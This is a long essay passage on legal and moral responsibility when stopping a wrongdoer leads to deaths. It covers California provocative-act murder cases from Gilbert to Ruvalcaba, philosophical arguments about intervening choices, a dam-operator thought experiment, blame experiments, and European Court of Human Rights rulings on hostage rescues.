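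A robber could still be guilty of murder when somebody else fired the fatal shot. Murder requires *malice*, which in law means an intention to kill, or doing something likely to kill in conscious disregard for life. Traynor pointed out that a robber who starts a gun battle acts with malice, so if his victim shoots back and kills someone, prosecutors don't need the felony-murder rule.

Later the same year, Traynor (1965), in *People v. Gilbert*, turned this remark into a doctrine. According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lee* (2023), a bank robber named Gilbert had opened fire on the police, who shot back and killed his accomplice, Weaver. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Gilbert of murdering Weaver merely because the robbery had led to Weaver's death. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, but Traynor added that the evidence would have supported a murder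 conviction on the ground that Gilbert started the shooting. He then set out what prosecutors would have to prove. As later judges have refined it, the doctrine has four main elements:

- *A life-endangering act.* The defendant or an accomplice must do something that is highly likely to provoke a deadly response and that goes beyond what the crime itself requires. Under *People v. Caldwell* (1984), a threat that is already inherent in the felony is not enough, even if it helped to provoke the shooting.
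- *Conscious disregard for life.* The person who does the act must know that it endangers life and do it anyway.
- *A killing in reasonable response.* Someone outside the gang, usually a victim or a police officer, must kill because of that act, and the response must be reasonable.
- *Proximate cause.* The death must be a natural and probable consequence of the act, and not the result of somebody else's independent choice.

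Traynor reasoned that the robber is responsible because a victim or officer who shoots back is responding to a "dilemma thrust upon" him by the robber. An agent that arranges for harm to follow if it is stopped puts whoever stops it in much the same position.

A robber can commit a provocative act without firing first. In *People v. Antick*, Sullivan (1975) recounted the court's 1970 holding that a liquor-store robber's threats to a victim's life could be sufficient provocation when the victims shot another robber dead. A kidnapper who holds a gun to a hostage's head and threatens to fire would be very unlikely to succeed in arguing that he provoked nobody.

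### Dead accomplices, human shields and revenge

Sullivan's own case involved a burglary in Upland in September 1973. Two police officers came upon Donald Bose in a parked car full of stolen goods. Bose pulled a gun and fired at one of them, and they returned fire and killed him. A jury convicted Frank Antick of the burglary and of murdering Bose. Sullivan held that no murder had taken place, so Antick could not be guilty of one. Murder means killing another person, and Bose's shots had led only to his own death. The police killing of Bose was the only homicide, and it was justifiable.

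The result would have been different with a third burglar. In Sullivan's example, one of three robbers starts a gun battle and the police kill the second. The first robber is then guilty of murder, and the third may be as well. A surviving robber also does not escape liability merely because the dead one was partly to blame. During the robbery in *Lee*, Kenny Lee and his driver, Choi, both pointed guns at a security guard outside a video store. Choi fired, and the guard shot back and killed him. Lee argued that Choi had caused his own death. The California Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 1996, holding that Lee's conduct was a substantial factor in the shooting whatever Choi had contributed.

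Human shields are harder to fit into the doctrine, because a shield is meant to stop people from shooting. In *Pizano v. Superior Court*, Clark (1978) considered a robbery in which two men forced their way into a house. A neighbour, Cuna, fetched his rifle, kicked the door partly open, saw two men, one of them armed, and went home to wait on his porch. One of the robbers mistook him for a policeman. The other, Esquivel, pointed a pistol at one of the occupants, Vaca, and said he would shoot him if the police intervened. The robbers then came out of the house with Vaca as a shield. Cuna did not realise that Vaca was there. He fired at Esquivel because the robbers were getting away and the police had not arrived, but he hit and killed Vaca. He stopped firing when he recognised Vaca.

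Anthony Pizano, whom prosecutors accused of being the other robber, had a good technical argument. *Gilbert* required the killing to be a response to the malicious act, and Cuna was responding only to the robbery, which is not enough, because he did not know about the shield. Clark agreed about Cuna's reasons but let the murder charge proceed. He thought the reasonable-response test did not suit shield cases, since the reasonable response to a shield is ordinarily not to shoot. But a robber takes a shield both to deter shots and to absorb them. He can foresee that a marksman may think he has a clear line, that an officer aiming at an accomplice may hit the hostage, or that somebody may not know the hostage is there. A jury could therefore find that Esquivel caused Vaca's death by using him as a shield, without finding that Cuna fired because of the shield.

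The ruling meant only that there was enough evidence to try Pizano. In a separate trial, a jury convicted Esquivel of first-degree murder. Clark also cited two older decisions that reached the same result with a shorter argument. In a 1934 Arkansas case, bank robbers forced a teller out the door with them, and a lawman waiting outside shot the teller by mistake. The court treated the robbers as having caused his death as much as if they had fired the shot themselves.

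The case against Esquivel in *Pizano* did not depend on whether Cuna was to blame, and that seems right. Cuna knew an armed robber was in the house, but Esquivel was not pointing the pistol at him when Cuna fired, and Cuna could have expected that his neighbours might be close by. Even if Cuna was careless, his carelessness was one of the dangers to which Esquivel exposed Vaca by pushing him out of the door.

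By contrast, the proximate-cause element can clear a defendant even when the killing was easy to predict. *People v. Cervantes* (Baxter 2001) arose from a birthday party that a street gang, the Alley Boys, held in Santa Ana in 1994. Israel Cervantes, a guest from another gang, shot and wounded an Alley Boy after an exchange of insults in which someone else had drawn a gun first. Within a minute or two, a group of Alley Boys saw Hector Cabrera, a member of Cervantes's gang, driving away and shot him dead. A gang expert testified that such revenge was to be expected, and a jury convicted Cervantes of murdering Cabrera.

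Baxter reversed the murder conviction. The Alley Boys had deliberately murdered a man who played no part in the earlier shooting. They were not shooting back at Cervantes or protecting themselves, and in Baxter's words "nobody forced" them to kill. He relied on the test of a free, deliberate and informed choice, which English courts also use. For contrast, he described a 1955 Indiana case in which a man instinctively kicked away a grenade thrown at him, and it killed a third person. The thrower remained guilty, as Shepherd had remained liable for his squib.

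Someone who stops an agent may deliberate for longer than the Alley Boys did, but she is trying to deal with a danger somebody else created, whereas they used the quarrel as an opportunity to commit murder.

### Whose state of mind counts

Under Traynor's original rules, an accomplice could be guilty of murder because of an act by another gang member that furthered their common plan, even if he had shown no disregard for life himself. The California Supreme Court ended this in *People v. Concha* (2009). Four men had chased Jimmy Lee Harris for more than a quarter of a mile through Los Angeles and cornered him against a fence, where at least one of them began stabbing him. Harris pulled out a pocketknife, fought back and killed one of the attackers, Max Sanchez. The court held that the surviving attackers could be guilty of murdering Sanchez, even in the first degree, but that each man's guilt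 depended on his own state of mind. A defendant can be guilty of murder through an accomplice's act only if he personally has malice.

California's Senate Bill 1437, in force since 2019, provides that malice may not be imputed to someone solely because he took part in a crime. It also allowed people convicted under some older theories of murder to apply for new sentences. Senate Bill 775, in force since 2022, extended this right to people convicted under any other theory that imputed malice solely because they took part in a crime. Appeal courts then disagreed about whether people convicted of provocative-act murder before *Concha* could apply.

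Timothy Antonelli was convicted before *Concha*. Early on New Year's Day 1991, he and two armed accomplices robbed a party in Ojai. He threw one of the hosts onto a couch, and at some point he left. In a struggle afterwards, a guest took one accomplice's gun and shot that accomplice dead. The judge told Antonelli's jury to ask whether "a person committing the crime" had acted with conscious disregard for life, and that person did not have to be Antonelli. Groban (2025), in *People v. Antonelli*, wrote for a unanimous court that people convicted before *Concha* are not automatically excluded from relief, and that judges must look at what the jury was asked to decide. A judge had already found, on an earlier petition, that Antonelli had played a major part in the robbery and had been recklessly indifferent to human life. Groban left a lower court to decide whether that finding barred him from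 trying again.

Two other applicants lost in the California Court of Appeal later in 2025. In *People v. Cunningham* (2025), the applicant had stood up through the open roof of a car in 1995 and shot at the police, who killed his only accomplice. His jury could convict him only by finding that he had committed the provocative act himself, so the malice was his own. In *People v. Venancio* (2025), Miguel Venancio's accomplices had fought a gun battle with a neighbour during a home robbery, and one of the accomplices died. Nobody established who shot him. Venancio had pleaded no contest to murder five months after *Concha*, and the judges reasoned that his conviction must therefore have rested on personal malice. That basis is weaker than the one in *Cunningham*, because no jury had considered Venancio's state of mind.

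The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Ruvalcaba* (2026) concerns a hostage killed by police. In 2014 Pablo Ruvalcaba drove three heavily armed men to a bank and parked on a side street to wait for them. He expected the robbery to take five minutes. The police arrived while the men were still inside, and the robbers took hostages and escaped in a hostage's car. During a long chase and gunfight, police gunfire killed one of the hostages. Ruvalcaba had seen some of the chase, abandoned his car and run home. He later pleaded guilty to first-degree felony murder and was sentenced to 25 years to life.

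The California Court of Appeal ordered a new sentence, for robbery only. Felony murder had never applied, because the police had fired the fatal shots. There was also no evidence that Ruvalcaba had committed provocative-act murder. The provocative act was the gunfight, not the planning of an armed robbery, so he could be guilty only if he had known that his accomplices intended a gunfight and had meant to help them. Witnesses described the robbers as confused and improvising, which suggests that they took hostages only because the original plan had failed. Other courts may not cite the decision as precedent, but it shows how far the law has moved since 1965. On the same day, the state's highest court also limited first-degree felony murder, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *California Supreme Court Narrows Felony Murder Rule in Resentencing Appeal* (2026). Someone who intends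 a killing, but neither strikes the fatal blow nor directly helps the killer, cannot now be guilty of first-degree felony murder.

*Groban* expressly left open whether an accomplice who did not commit the provocative act can be guilty of murder. Under the approach in *Ruvalcaba*, he can be, but only if he meant to help with that act. An arranger's driver or lookout who knows nothing of the hostages would then be liable for the crime he joined but not for the hostages' deaths.

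### Whether it matters who fired

Ruvalcaba's guilty plea would have made more sense under the *proximate-cause rule*, a version of felony murder in which a felon is guilty if the felony foreseeably led to the death, whoever fired. Courts in Pennsylvania and Michigan had used that reasoning to convict robbers who provoked gunfire in which a policeman fired the fatal bullet, though by 1965 both states had made an exception when the person killed was one of the felons. Traynor instead adopted the *agency rule*, which covers only killings by the felons themselves, and cited earlier decisions from Massachusetts, Illinois, Kentucky and North Carolina.

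Washington asked for the same exception, which would have been enough to clear him. Traynor thought it too narrow, because a robber's guilt would then depend on whether his victim's bullet happened to hit an accomplice or a passer-by. He preferred to exclude from felony murder all killings by people resisting the robbery.

| Death during a robbery | Felony murder under the agency rule? | Felony murder under the proximate-cause rule? | Provocative-act murder? |
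|---|---|---|---|
| A robber's gun goes off and kills a clerk | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Two unarmed robbers run away, and the owner chases and kills one | No | Yes, unless the state excludes dead accomplices | No |
| Police return a robber's fire and kill a bystander | No | Yes | Yes, if the response was reasonable |
| A neighbour shoots a hostage whom a robber is using as a shield | No | Yes | A jury may find that it was |

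Traynor objected to the proximate-cause rule mainly because he thought it unfair. Two robbers may behave identically, yet only one is guilty of murder because his victim kept a revolver in the desk and killed someone with it. A robber has little control over the victim's response once the robbery has begun. Traynor also doubted that such a penalty would reliably deter anyone, and he quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that hanging "one thief in every thousand by lot" would discourage theft better.

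Justice Burke, who dissented in *Washington*, replied that robbers have more control than this suggests, because they can drop their weapons or surrender. He also pointed out that a robber who fires can't control the bullet once it has left the gun, and nobody thinks this excuses him. Whether a robber is caught can also depend on how the victim responds, but robbers who are caught are still punished. Burke thought robbers would learn from Traynor's opinion that they could wave guns in people's faces without fear of a murder conviction as long as they did not shoot first. He thought the law should not allow for "sporting considerations" about who fired.

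Burke was right that luck cannot be a decisive objection. Provocative-act murder depends on luck too, since a robber who opens fire on the police is guilty of murder if the police kill a bystander but not if they miss everyone. In *Pizano*, the prosecutors used Traynor's argument against the defendant, saying that if Pizano escaped the charge because Cuna had not seen the hostage, Pizano's guilt would depend on what was in someone else's mind.

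Burke's reply does not answer a narrower version of the objection. Even if luck may decide whether someone who has shown a murderer's disregard for life is guilty of murder or of something less, it is much harder to justify letting luck make a murderer of someone who has shown no such disregard. One of Traynor's two unarmed robbers, for example, might already be under arrest when the shop owner kills the other. The provocative-act doctrine avoids that result, and the requirement of personal malice in *Concha* avoids it more completely. Burke's fear about robbers who do not shoot first is also much weaker now that a threat to kill can be enough provocation.

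The unfairness is smaller still when the defendant is an arranger. Washington did not want Carpenter to have a gun, but Esquivel used Vaca as a shield against anyone who might shoot. The danger that others would shoot Vaca was part of Esquivel's plan, so he can hardly complain that his guilt depends on what they did.

### What "reasonable" does for the stopper

A person can be guilty of murder for provoking a killing, even if the killer responded reasonably and lawfully. For example, if a robber opens fire in a street and a police officer reasonably shoots back, killing a passer-by, the officer may have a complete defence while the robber can be guilty of murder. Under California's standard jury instruction, such a death counted in law as an unlawful killing by the surviving robber.

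Under *Gilbert*, the robber can be guilty only if the officer's response was reasonable, so jurors have to judge the officer's act first. The proximate-cause rule gives them less reason to judge it, since a careless shot by a frightened officer may be just as foreseeable as a careful one.

Judges have not always required jurors to consider whether the response was reasonable. The instruction at Antonelli's trial included the word "reasonably", but the one at Cunningham's required only that an officer had killed in response to the provocation. The judge at Cervantes's trial refused his request for an instruction that the Alley Boys' response had to be reasonable. A conviction for provocative-act murder therefore does not always show that the jury found the shooting reasonable.

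A finding that the officer acted unreasonably would not necessarily clear the robber. Traynor said that a reasonable response is not an independent cause of death, but this does not imply that every unreasonable response is one. The authorities that Baxter collected treat only extraordinary and abnormal events as independent causes, and a hasty shot in a gunfight is neither extraordinary nor abnormal. After *Pizano*, the jury in a shield case need not find that the response was reasonable, so the robber can be guilty whether or not the officer is also to blame.

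The judges in *Ruvalcaba* decided the driver's case on his state of mind, so they did not consider whether the police should have fired at a car with hostages in it. Any justification the officers had for firing did not depend on him.

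## What the stopper knew and whether anyone chose again after the stop

The hostage in Ruvalcaba's case died from police bullets. If the police had instead chased the car without firing, and a robber had shot her because they would not turn back, many people would blame the police less, because the robber would have chosen to shoot after the police chose to keep chasing. The four views of the stopper's responsibility disagree about whether such a later choice matters and how much depends on what the stopper knew.

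### Hostages, shields and automatic mechanisms

Lazar, in Boston Review, contrasted two ways of using civilians in war. If side A threatens to kill hostages unless side B withdraws, and B stays, the hostages die only if A then decides to kill them. If A uses civilians as shields, B's decision to use force that will harm them is "necessary and sufficient" for the harm. So anyone who discounts the hostages' deaths because of A's later choice can't discount the shields' deaths for that reason.

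An automatic mechanism falls between a kidnapper's threat and a lit fuse. The arranger supplies the means of harm, as a kidnapper does, but nobody decides anything after the stop, so the stopper's act is the last free act before the harm. If she knows about the mechanism, she can be almost as sure of the result as if she had lit a fuse.

| Case | Whose weapon does the harm? | Who makes the last choice? |
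|---|---|---|
| Hostage | The arranger's | The arranger |
| Automatic mechanism | The arranger's | The stopper |
| Human shield | The stopper's | The stopper |

Some mechanisms are closer to the hostage case. If a bomb has a ten-minute timer and the arranger keeps the code that cancels it, he can still prevent the harm after the stop, so he chooses again if he lets the timer run out.

Without such a delay, Gewirth's argument does not help the stopper, and Bazargan's reason for discounting harm we enable is weaker. The arranger built the device, but a person who knowingly steps on his tripwire while a bystander is next to the bomb has plausibly killed the bystander too.

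Foot's complaint that wrongdoers should not be able to make other people guilty still holds, and it applies equally to kidnappers and to people who build bombs, with the same limits. The English approach in *Pagett* also still applies, since Pagett made no further choice between the officers' shots and Gail Kinchen's death. The argument from deterrence holds only for mechanisms that the arranger announces.

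If someone's later choice to carry out the harm reduced the stopper's blame, a kidnapper could put more blame on the police by setting a timer to kill the hostage instead of doing it himself. That would be odd if the police were equally sure in both cases that the hostage would die. It is easier to accept if they were less sure about the kidnapper because he might lose his nerve, but then the difference in blame comes from the probability of the harm, not from his freedom to choose.

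### Whether a later choice reduces blame

Blomberg (2023) argued in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* that one person can be fully blameworthy for what another freely does. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, believing there is a 0.8 chance that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar freely decides to do so. In a second version, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of killing him.

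Blomberg thinks Stringer is fully blameworthy for the killing in both versions. By "fully" he means that Stringer has no excuse and that his blame is proportional to the badness he intended and foresaw. Omar is presumably fully blameworthy too. Blomberg argues that we directly control only our decisions and bodily movements. Once Stringer has spoken or pulled the trigger, the rest is out of his control. In both versions he intended Mouzone's death, foresaw it and brought it about in roughly the way he expected.

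Blomberg rejects the objection that nobody can cause another person's free choice. If that were true, he replies, ordinary social life would make little sense, since people ask for directions and get answers. He also imagines that Stringer has poisoned Mouzone and Omar holds the antidote. Omar decides whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if he withholds the antidote, the poison is still a cause of the death.

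Blomberg argued only for cases in which the first person intends the second person's act, so his argument does not show that police officers are to blame when they storm a building and the kidnapper shoots his hostage. He thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrongdoing is also responsible for it, but less than fully blameworthy. His conditions for blame also require that the first act be wrong and that it show ill will or a lack of concern. Officers with good reason to go in meet neither condition. The argument does rule out the defence that the kidnapper's free choice clears the officers whatever their reasons were.

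A more modest claim is that later choices reduce responsibility without removing it. The philosopher Adam Hosein has suggested that people are less responsible for a harm the further they are from it in the chain of causes. Another philosopher replied by imagining ten people who find a tiny fire in a house, know that the owner is trapped inside, and decide to make the fire bigger. In one version, they stand in a line and pass logs to the person at the end, who throws them on the fire. In the other, they stand in a circle and each throws logs on. Hosein's view implies that most of the people in the line are less responsible than they would have been in the circle, which is very hard to believe.

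Hosein's critic suggested that distance seems to matter because people further back usually know less. A shop assistant who sells a gun rarely knows what the buyer will do with it, whereas a friend who lends a gun for a robbery does. But a longer chain is not always less predictable, since four relay runners may be more likely to get a baton to the finish than one runner covering the whole distance.

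These examples do not settle the question for stoppers. The ten people share a murderous aim, and the critic set aside cases in which one person's act provokes another's without supplying the means for it. Officers who storm a building may provoke a kidnapper to kill, but they do not supply his gun. Someone could therefore accept everything said about the fire and still agree with Bazargan that provoking a killing is less serious than committing one.

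The later choice may instead make the kidnapper's conduct worse. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward 2016) compares two cases. In the first, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In the second, the worker forgets the parking brake and the wind pushes the bulldozer into something. Bazargan-Forward argues that the vandal, unlike the wind, wrongs the worker as well as the owner of the property, because he uses what the worker did for a purpose the worker rejects and so makes the worker liable to pay for the damage.

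If this is right, a kidnapper who shoots a hostage after a careless police assault wrongs the police as well as the hostage. Bazargan-Forward thinks this can make the person who acts later liable to more harm in defence of the victims. If the only way to prevent the damage was to break the vandal's wrist, and the damage alone was not quite serious enough to justify that, the added benefit of sparing the worker liability for the damage could justify it. But he leaves open whether the vandal's choice makes the worker's carelessness any less bad, so the argument adds to the kidnapper's wrongs without showing that the police did less wrong.

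The argument does not apply to an automatic mechanism, because the later actor is then the stopper. She does not use the arranger's work for a purpose he rejects, since he built the device to go off when somebody stopped him. He may still wrong her by forcing a terrible choice on her, but that is a different complaint, and it would be just as strong if the harm depended on a kidnapper instead of a device.

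### Five stoppers

Suppose an engineer at a dam is about to flood a village and kill 50 people, and his employer can prevent it only by cutting off his access to the controls. He has rigged the controls so that cutting him off will open another gate and drown 200 people in the next valley. Five managers face this situation separately, and each cuts him off.

The first manager does not know about the second gate and has no reason to suspect it. Like the administrator who disabled Davis Lu's account, she is a cause of what follows but is not to blame for it. Her ignorance is an excuse rather than a justification, because saving 50 people still does not outweigh the 200 deaths.

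The second has seen the wiring and is certain that it works. She has no excuse, and on the view that every death counts in full, she has no justification either. The 200 deaths would weigh no more than the 50 only with a discount of at least 0.75. If the second gate threatened only ten people, she could be justified in cutting the engineer off.

The third manager has heard the engineer's threat but suspects a bluff. After looking at the evidence, she reasonably estimates a 10 per cent chance that the second gate will open. If she cuts him off, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 200 = 20, compared with 50 if she leaves him alone. If expected harm is what counts, the stop is proportionate even with no discount. It would be disproportionate if the chance were above 25 per cent, or above 33 per cent with a discount of 0.25. Her estimate of the probability therefore matters more than a modest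 discount would. If the true chance is 30 per cent and she puts it at 10 per cent, she has underestimated the expected harm by two-thirds.

When the threat comes from a kidnapper, the stopper has to estimate both whether he can carry it out and whether he would. If there is a 50 per cent chance that he has a bomb and a 20 per cent chance that he would use it, the chance of an explosion is 10 per cent. Bazargan-Forward points out that the earlier actor's conduct is often less risky than the later actor's because the chances multiply in this way. This partly explains why the idea that later choices reduce blame is appealing. But the dam and the bomb are equally dangerous if each has a 10 per cent chance of causing the harm, and the victims have no obvious reason to care which kind of threat they face.

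If the third manager is unlucky and the gate opens, 150 more people will die than if she had done nothing. Some philosophers would say she was justified, because rightness depends on the evidence a person has. Others would say she acted wrongly but has a complete excuse. Neither group should blame her. Still, such decisions will not always turn out well. If ten managers at ten dams made the same decision, each facing a separate threat with a 10 per cent chance of being real, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one would set off a disaster.

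The fourth manager makes the same decision on the same evidence, but she could have sent a technician to inspect the wiring first. If the inspection would have shown whether the threat was real, she could have waited for the result and cut the engineer off only if it was not.

| Decision | Deaths if the threat is real (10%) | Deaths if it is a bluff (90%) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the engineer alone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
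| Cut him off at once | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| Check, then decide | 50 | 0 | 5, plus any caused by the delay |

Checking is the best choice unless the delay is likely to cause 15 or more further deaths. Cutting him off at once is proportionate, since 20 is less than 50, but it may not be necessary, because a safer option was available. Skipping the check makes the fourth manager careless even if the threat turns out to be a bluff. She is normally less to blame than someone who knows that 200 people will die, but the difference shrinks if she didn't check because she did not want to know the answer.

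People seem to take carelessness of this kind seriously. Nobes et al. (2023) asked 300 people about someone who unintentionally killed a suspected intruder with either a bat or a gun. The victim turned out to be a burglar or a family friend. Participants' views of how negligent the killer had been substantially affected how much they blamed him, how wrong they thought the act was and how much punishment they wanted, while the weapon and the victim's identity each had only a slight effect.

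The fifth manager hopes the gate will open, because she has an enemy in the next valley. If she is sure the threat is real, her position is much like Stringer's, and Blomberg's argument would make her fully blameworthy for the deaths. The engineer would also remain to blame. Under Hart and Honoré's legal test, however, her free and informed decision to exploit his trap could relieve him of criminal responsibility for the deaths, though not for setting the trap. Blomberg rejects a moral version of that test.

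Her case is less clear if the chance of disaster is only 10 per cent, no check is possible and she would be right to cut the engineer off anyway. The 50 villagers need her to act whatever she hopes for. Some philosophers think a bad intention can make an act wrong, and others think it shows only something bad about the person. The second view seems better here, since it would be strange to tell her that she must leave the villagers to drown unless she can improve her motives first. She can still deserve blame for wanting the deaths.

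All five managers have the right to control who operates the dam, but some stoppers have no right to stop the agent. Suppose a rival gang storms a kidnapper's house to steal the ransom, knowing that he will probably shoot the hostage, and he does. Under Gewirth's principle, the gang would not be to blame for her death because the kidnapper chose to shoot, which is very hard to accept. The gang risked the hostage's life for money. The police might have been justified in taking the same risk to free her, but the gang lacks that justification because it had no intention of freeing her.

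The agent may also have done nothing wrong. If a thief ties up a lifeguard and a swimmer drowns, the death results from stopping the lifeguard, but the lifeguard did not arrange it in any blameworthy sense. Arguments for shifting blame away from the stopper all depend on the agent having done something wrong.

### How people assign blame in experiments

Cushman (2008) found that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by the mental state of the person who did it, but that their judgements of blame and punishment also depend on whether that person caused the harm. One strange exception was that people judge someone who tries and fails to cause a harm more leniently if the same harm then happens for an unrelated reason than if it does not happen at all. An unrelated event can hardly make the attempt less blameworthy, so this result is a reason not to treat people's reactions as a measure of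 the blame someone deserves.

According to earlier research cited in *Manipulating morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015), people blame one person less for a harm if a second person then voluntarily does something immoral that directly causes it. That fits the idea that a kidnapper's choice reduces the blame on the police. But people also blame a selfish person less for using an intermediary, even when he knew what the intermediary would do and involved him for that reason. Anyone who thinks people are wrong to reduce the blame in this case has some reason to doubt the earlier judgement too.

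Phillips and Shaw studied the effect in the other direction, testing whether the first person's intentions change how much people blame the second. This direction matters more for shields and automatic mechanisms. In their first study, 78 Americans recruited online read about a government that destroyed its country's farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raided a village across the border, stole food and killed people. Half the participants read that the government had planned the raid, and half that it had destroyed the food by accident. The workers knew nothing of any plan. Participants' average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 4.35 when the government had planned the raid and 5.32 when it had not. The gap was about three-fifths of the typical spread in ratings (an effect size of 0.62).

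A second study, with 334 people, kept the government's plan the same and changed only which village the workers attacked. Participants blamed the workers slightly less if they attacked the village the government had in mind (3.89) than if they attacked a different one (4.27), an effect size of 0.22. Blame for the government was almost identical in both versions, so the difference in blame for the workers did not come from blame shifting to the government.

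Three more studies counted against the idea that participants were dividing a fixed amount of blame. The lower blame for the workers went with a belief that the government had "made" them attack. Participants' judgments of how badly the government had behaved did not explain the lower blame. Participants also did not think the circumstances put more pressure on the workers when the government had created those circumstances deliberately.

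People therefore sometimes blame a person less when someone else has manoeuvred them into doing harm. They may be wrong to do so. The workers had the same knowledge and options in both versions of the first study, so on Zimmerman's view and the 2021 account they should have been equally to blame. To defend the participants' judgments, one would have to argue that being part of someone else's plan reduces a person's blame even if they know nothing about the plan.

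The effect also may not extend to most stoppers. The government in the story wanted the workers to attack, whereas an arranger who uses hostages or shields to deter an attack wants the stopper to hold back. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, used a case closer to this. A woman gave her sick husband an overdose and called an ambulance, the ambulance centre ignored the call, and he died. According to Phillips and Shaw, participants always blamed the later party slightly more, and did not blame it less when the first party had acted intentionally. Phillips and Shaw attribute this to the woman wanting her husband to die but not intending the centre to ignore her call. If this explanation is right, people may be more lenient towards an army that shells a village when they think the guerrillas wanted the shelling for propaganda than when they think the guerrillas wanted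 to prevent it.

Murray and Lombrozo (2016), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, separated several kinds of influence in seven experiments, each with 480 participants. In one of the six stories, a tourist on top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over a table, which kills another man. Participants rated the businessman's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7. The results table gives average ratings for the second person across all six stories, depending on whether he wanted the death or only foresaw it.

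| What changes about the first person | Second person wants the death | Second person only foresees it |
|---|---|---|
| He intends the second person's act, instead of only foreseeing it | 5.83 falls to 5.47 | 4.02 falls to 3.59 |
| He also intends the death | 5.44 falls to 4.87 | 3.59 rises to 3.74 |
| He controls the second person's mind, for example with a drug | 5.42 falls to 3.63 | 3.56 falls to 3.22 |

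Mind control made by far the biggest difference, but only when the second person wanted the death. The last two changes in the right-hand column are not statistically significant. That column applies to most stoppers, who foresee the arranged harm but do not want it. The first person's intentions had little effect there. The second person's own intentions mattered a great deal, with those who wanted the death scoring 1.1 to 1.8 points higher than those who only foresaw it.

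In a separate experiment, average ratings of the second person were almost the same whether they foresaw the death (about 4.06) or not (about 3.99). This is surprising, because knowledge seems to make an enormous difference between the first two managers at the dam. The reason may be that the businessman who foresaw Cedric's death was jumping up to avoid being scalded, and participants may have thought he could do little else. Murray and Lombrozo also combined ratings of causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame into a single score, so the averages don't measure blame alone.

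Two surveys asked about wars in which fighters position themselves among civilians. *Motivated Causal Reasoning and Responsibility for Civilian Casualties in Military Conflicts* reports an experiment on a broadly representative sample in Poland, using invented incidents between Russia and Ukraine. Participants did not hold attackers significantly less responsible for hitting a public building when defending soldiers had moved into it. They held attackers more responsible if the attackers were Russian. But when civilians had moved to the defenders' location, participants gave the defenders more of the blame if they were Ukrainian, perhaps because Poles expected more of the side they supported.

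*How Do Civilians Attribute Blame for State Indiscriminate Violence?* (Pechenkina, Bausch and Skinner, 2019) uses a survey of 2,022 people in Ukraine, where rebels had regularly attacked government positions from residential areas. The researchers, as Pechenkina described in Good Authority, asked respondents what they thought when they saw a destroyed apartment building in Slovyansk. One answer was that government attacks on residential areas are a crime even if the army was returning fire. Another was that one should find out whether the army was returning fire before blaming it. The 7 per cent of respondents who had experienced bombing in the previous year were 50 percentage points more likely than the others to choose the first answer. Among residents of Donetsk province, who all lived near the fighting, the gap was 20 points.

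Bombing was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, although Pechenkina and colleagues adjusted for language, ethnicity and other characteristics. If experience of bombing does change people's answers, it is unclear which group judges better. People living in safety could excuse the army with little consequence for themselves, and people who had been bombed had reason to be angry with it whether or not rebels had fired from their street.

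## What rescuers owe hostages when they end a siege

The fourth manager at the dam was careless because she did not check the engineer's threat before cutting him off. Police and soldiers who end a siege can make the same kind of mistake, and the captor's guilt, however great, does not excuse it.

The European Court of Human Rights has examined several such operations under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. State agents may use lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" for certain purposes, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. States must also take reasonable steps to protect people from dangers the authorities know about. The Court hears claims against states and does not try individuals, so a judgment against a state does not show that any particular officer is to blame.

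The European Court of Human Rights first judged the planning of an operation separately from the decision to shoot in *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had killed three members of the IRA, believing that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and their car contained no bomb. The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because those superiors had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

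### Three sieges before the European Court

On Christmas Eve 1993, Lefteris Andronicou was holding his fiancée, Elsie Constantinou, hostage with a shotgun in a flat in Chlorakas, outside Paphos in Cyprus. The police negotiated for hours but came to believe he would kill her and himself at midnight. Shortly before then, officers from a special unit stormed the flat with submachine guns. Andronicou fired twice, hitting an officer and Constantinou. The officers hit him with more than two dozen bullets and also hit her, and both died.

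In *Andronicou and Constantinou v. Cyprus* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights held by five votes to four that there had been no violation of Article 2. The majority thought it regrettable that the officers had used so much firepower, but would not replace the judgement of men acting in the heat of the moment with their own detached reflection. The officers had orders to fire only if a life was in danger, and they had reason to fear that Andronicou had other weapons. According to Hellicar's *MMAD ‘did not use excessive force’ in Chlorakas shoot-out*, the dissenters included Georgis Pikis, the head of Cyprus's Supreme Court.

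One judge argued, in a separate opinion published by the European Court of Human Rights, that force is absolutely necessary only if there is "no other possible course of action". Taken literally, that standard is too strict, because the police can always wait. The judge's criticism of the lack of care in the plan and of how commanders led the unit is harder to dismiss. The commanders had most of a day to prepare, so they could not claim the allowance the Court made for officers under fire.

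In October 2002, forty-one Chechen rebels took more than 800 people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre and set up explosives among them. After three days, special forces filled the building with a knockout gas and stormed it. The Moscow Times (2011) put the number of hostages who died at 130, including ten children.

In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in the decision to storm the theatre or to use the gas. Mass deaths were a real and immediate risk, and the authorities had every reason to think an assault was the lesser evil. The gas was dangerous, but it made an explosion less likely and left the hostages a good chance of survival if the rescue went well.

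During the rescue, the services shared too little information, the evacuation began late, and there was too little suitable treatment and equipment at the scene. The Court found that these failures violated Article 2, as did the inadequate investigation afterwards. It examined the evacuation more strictly than the assault because the authorities had more control over it and more time to prepare.

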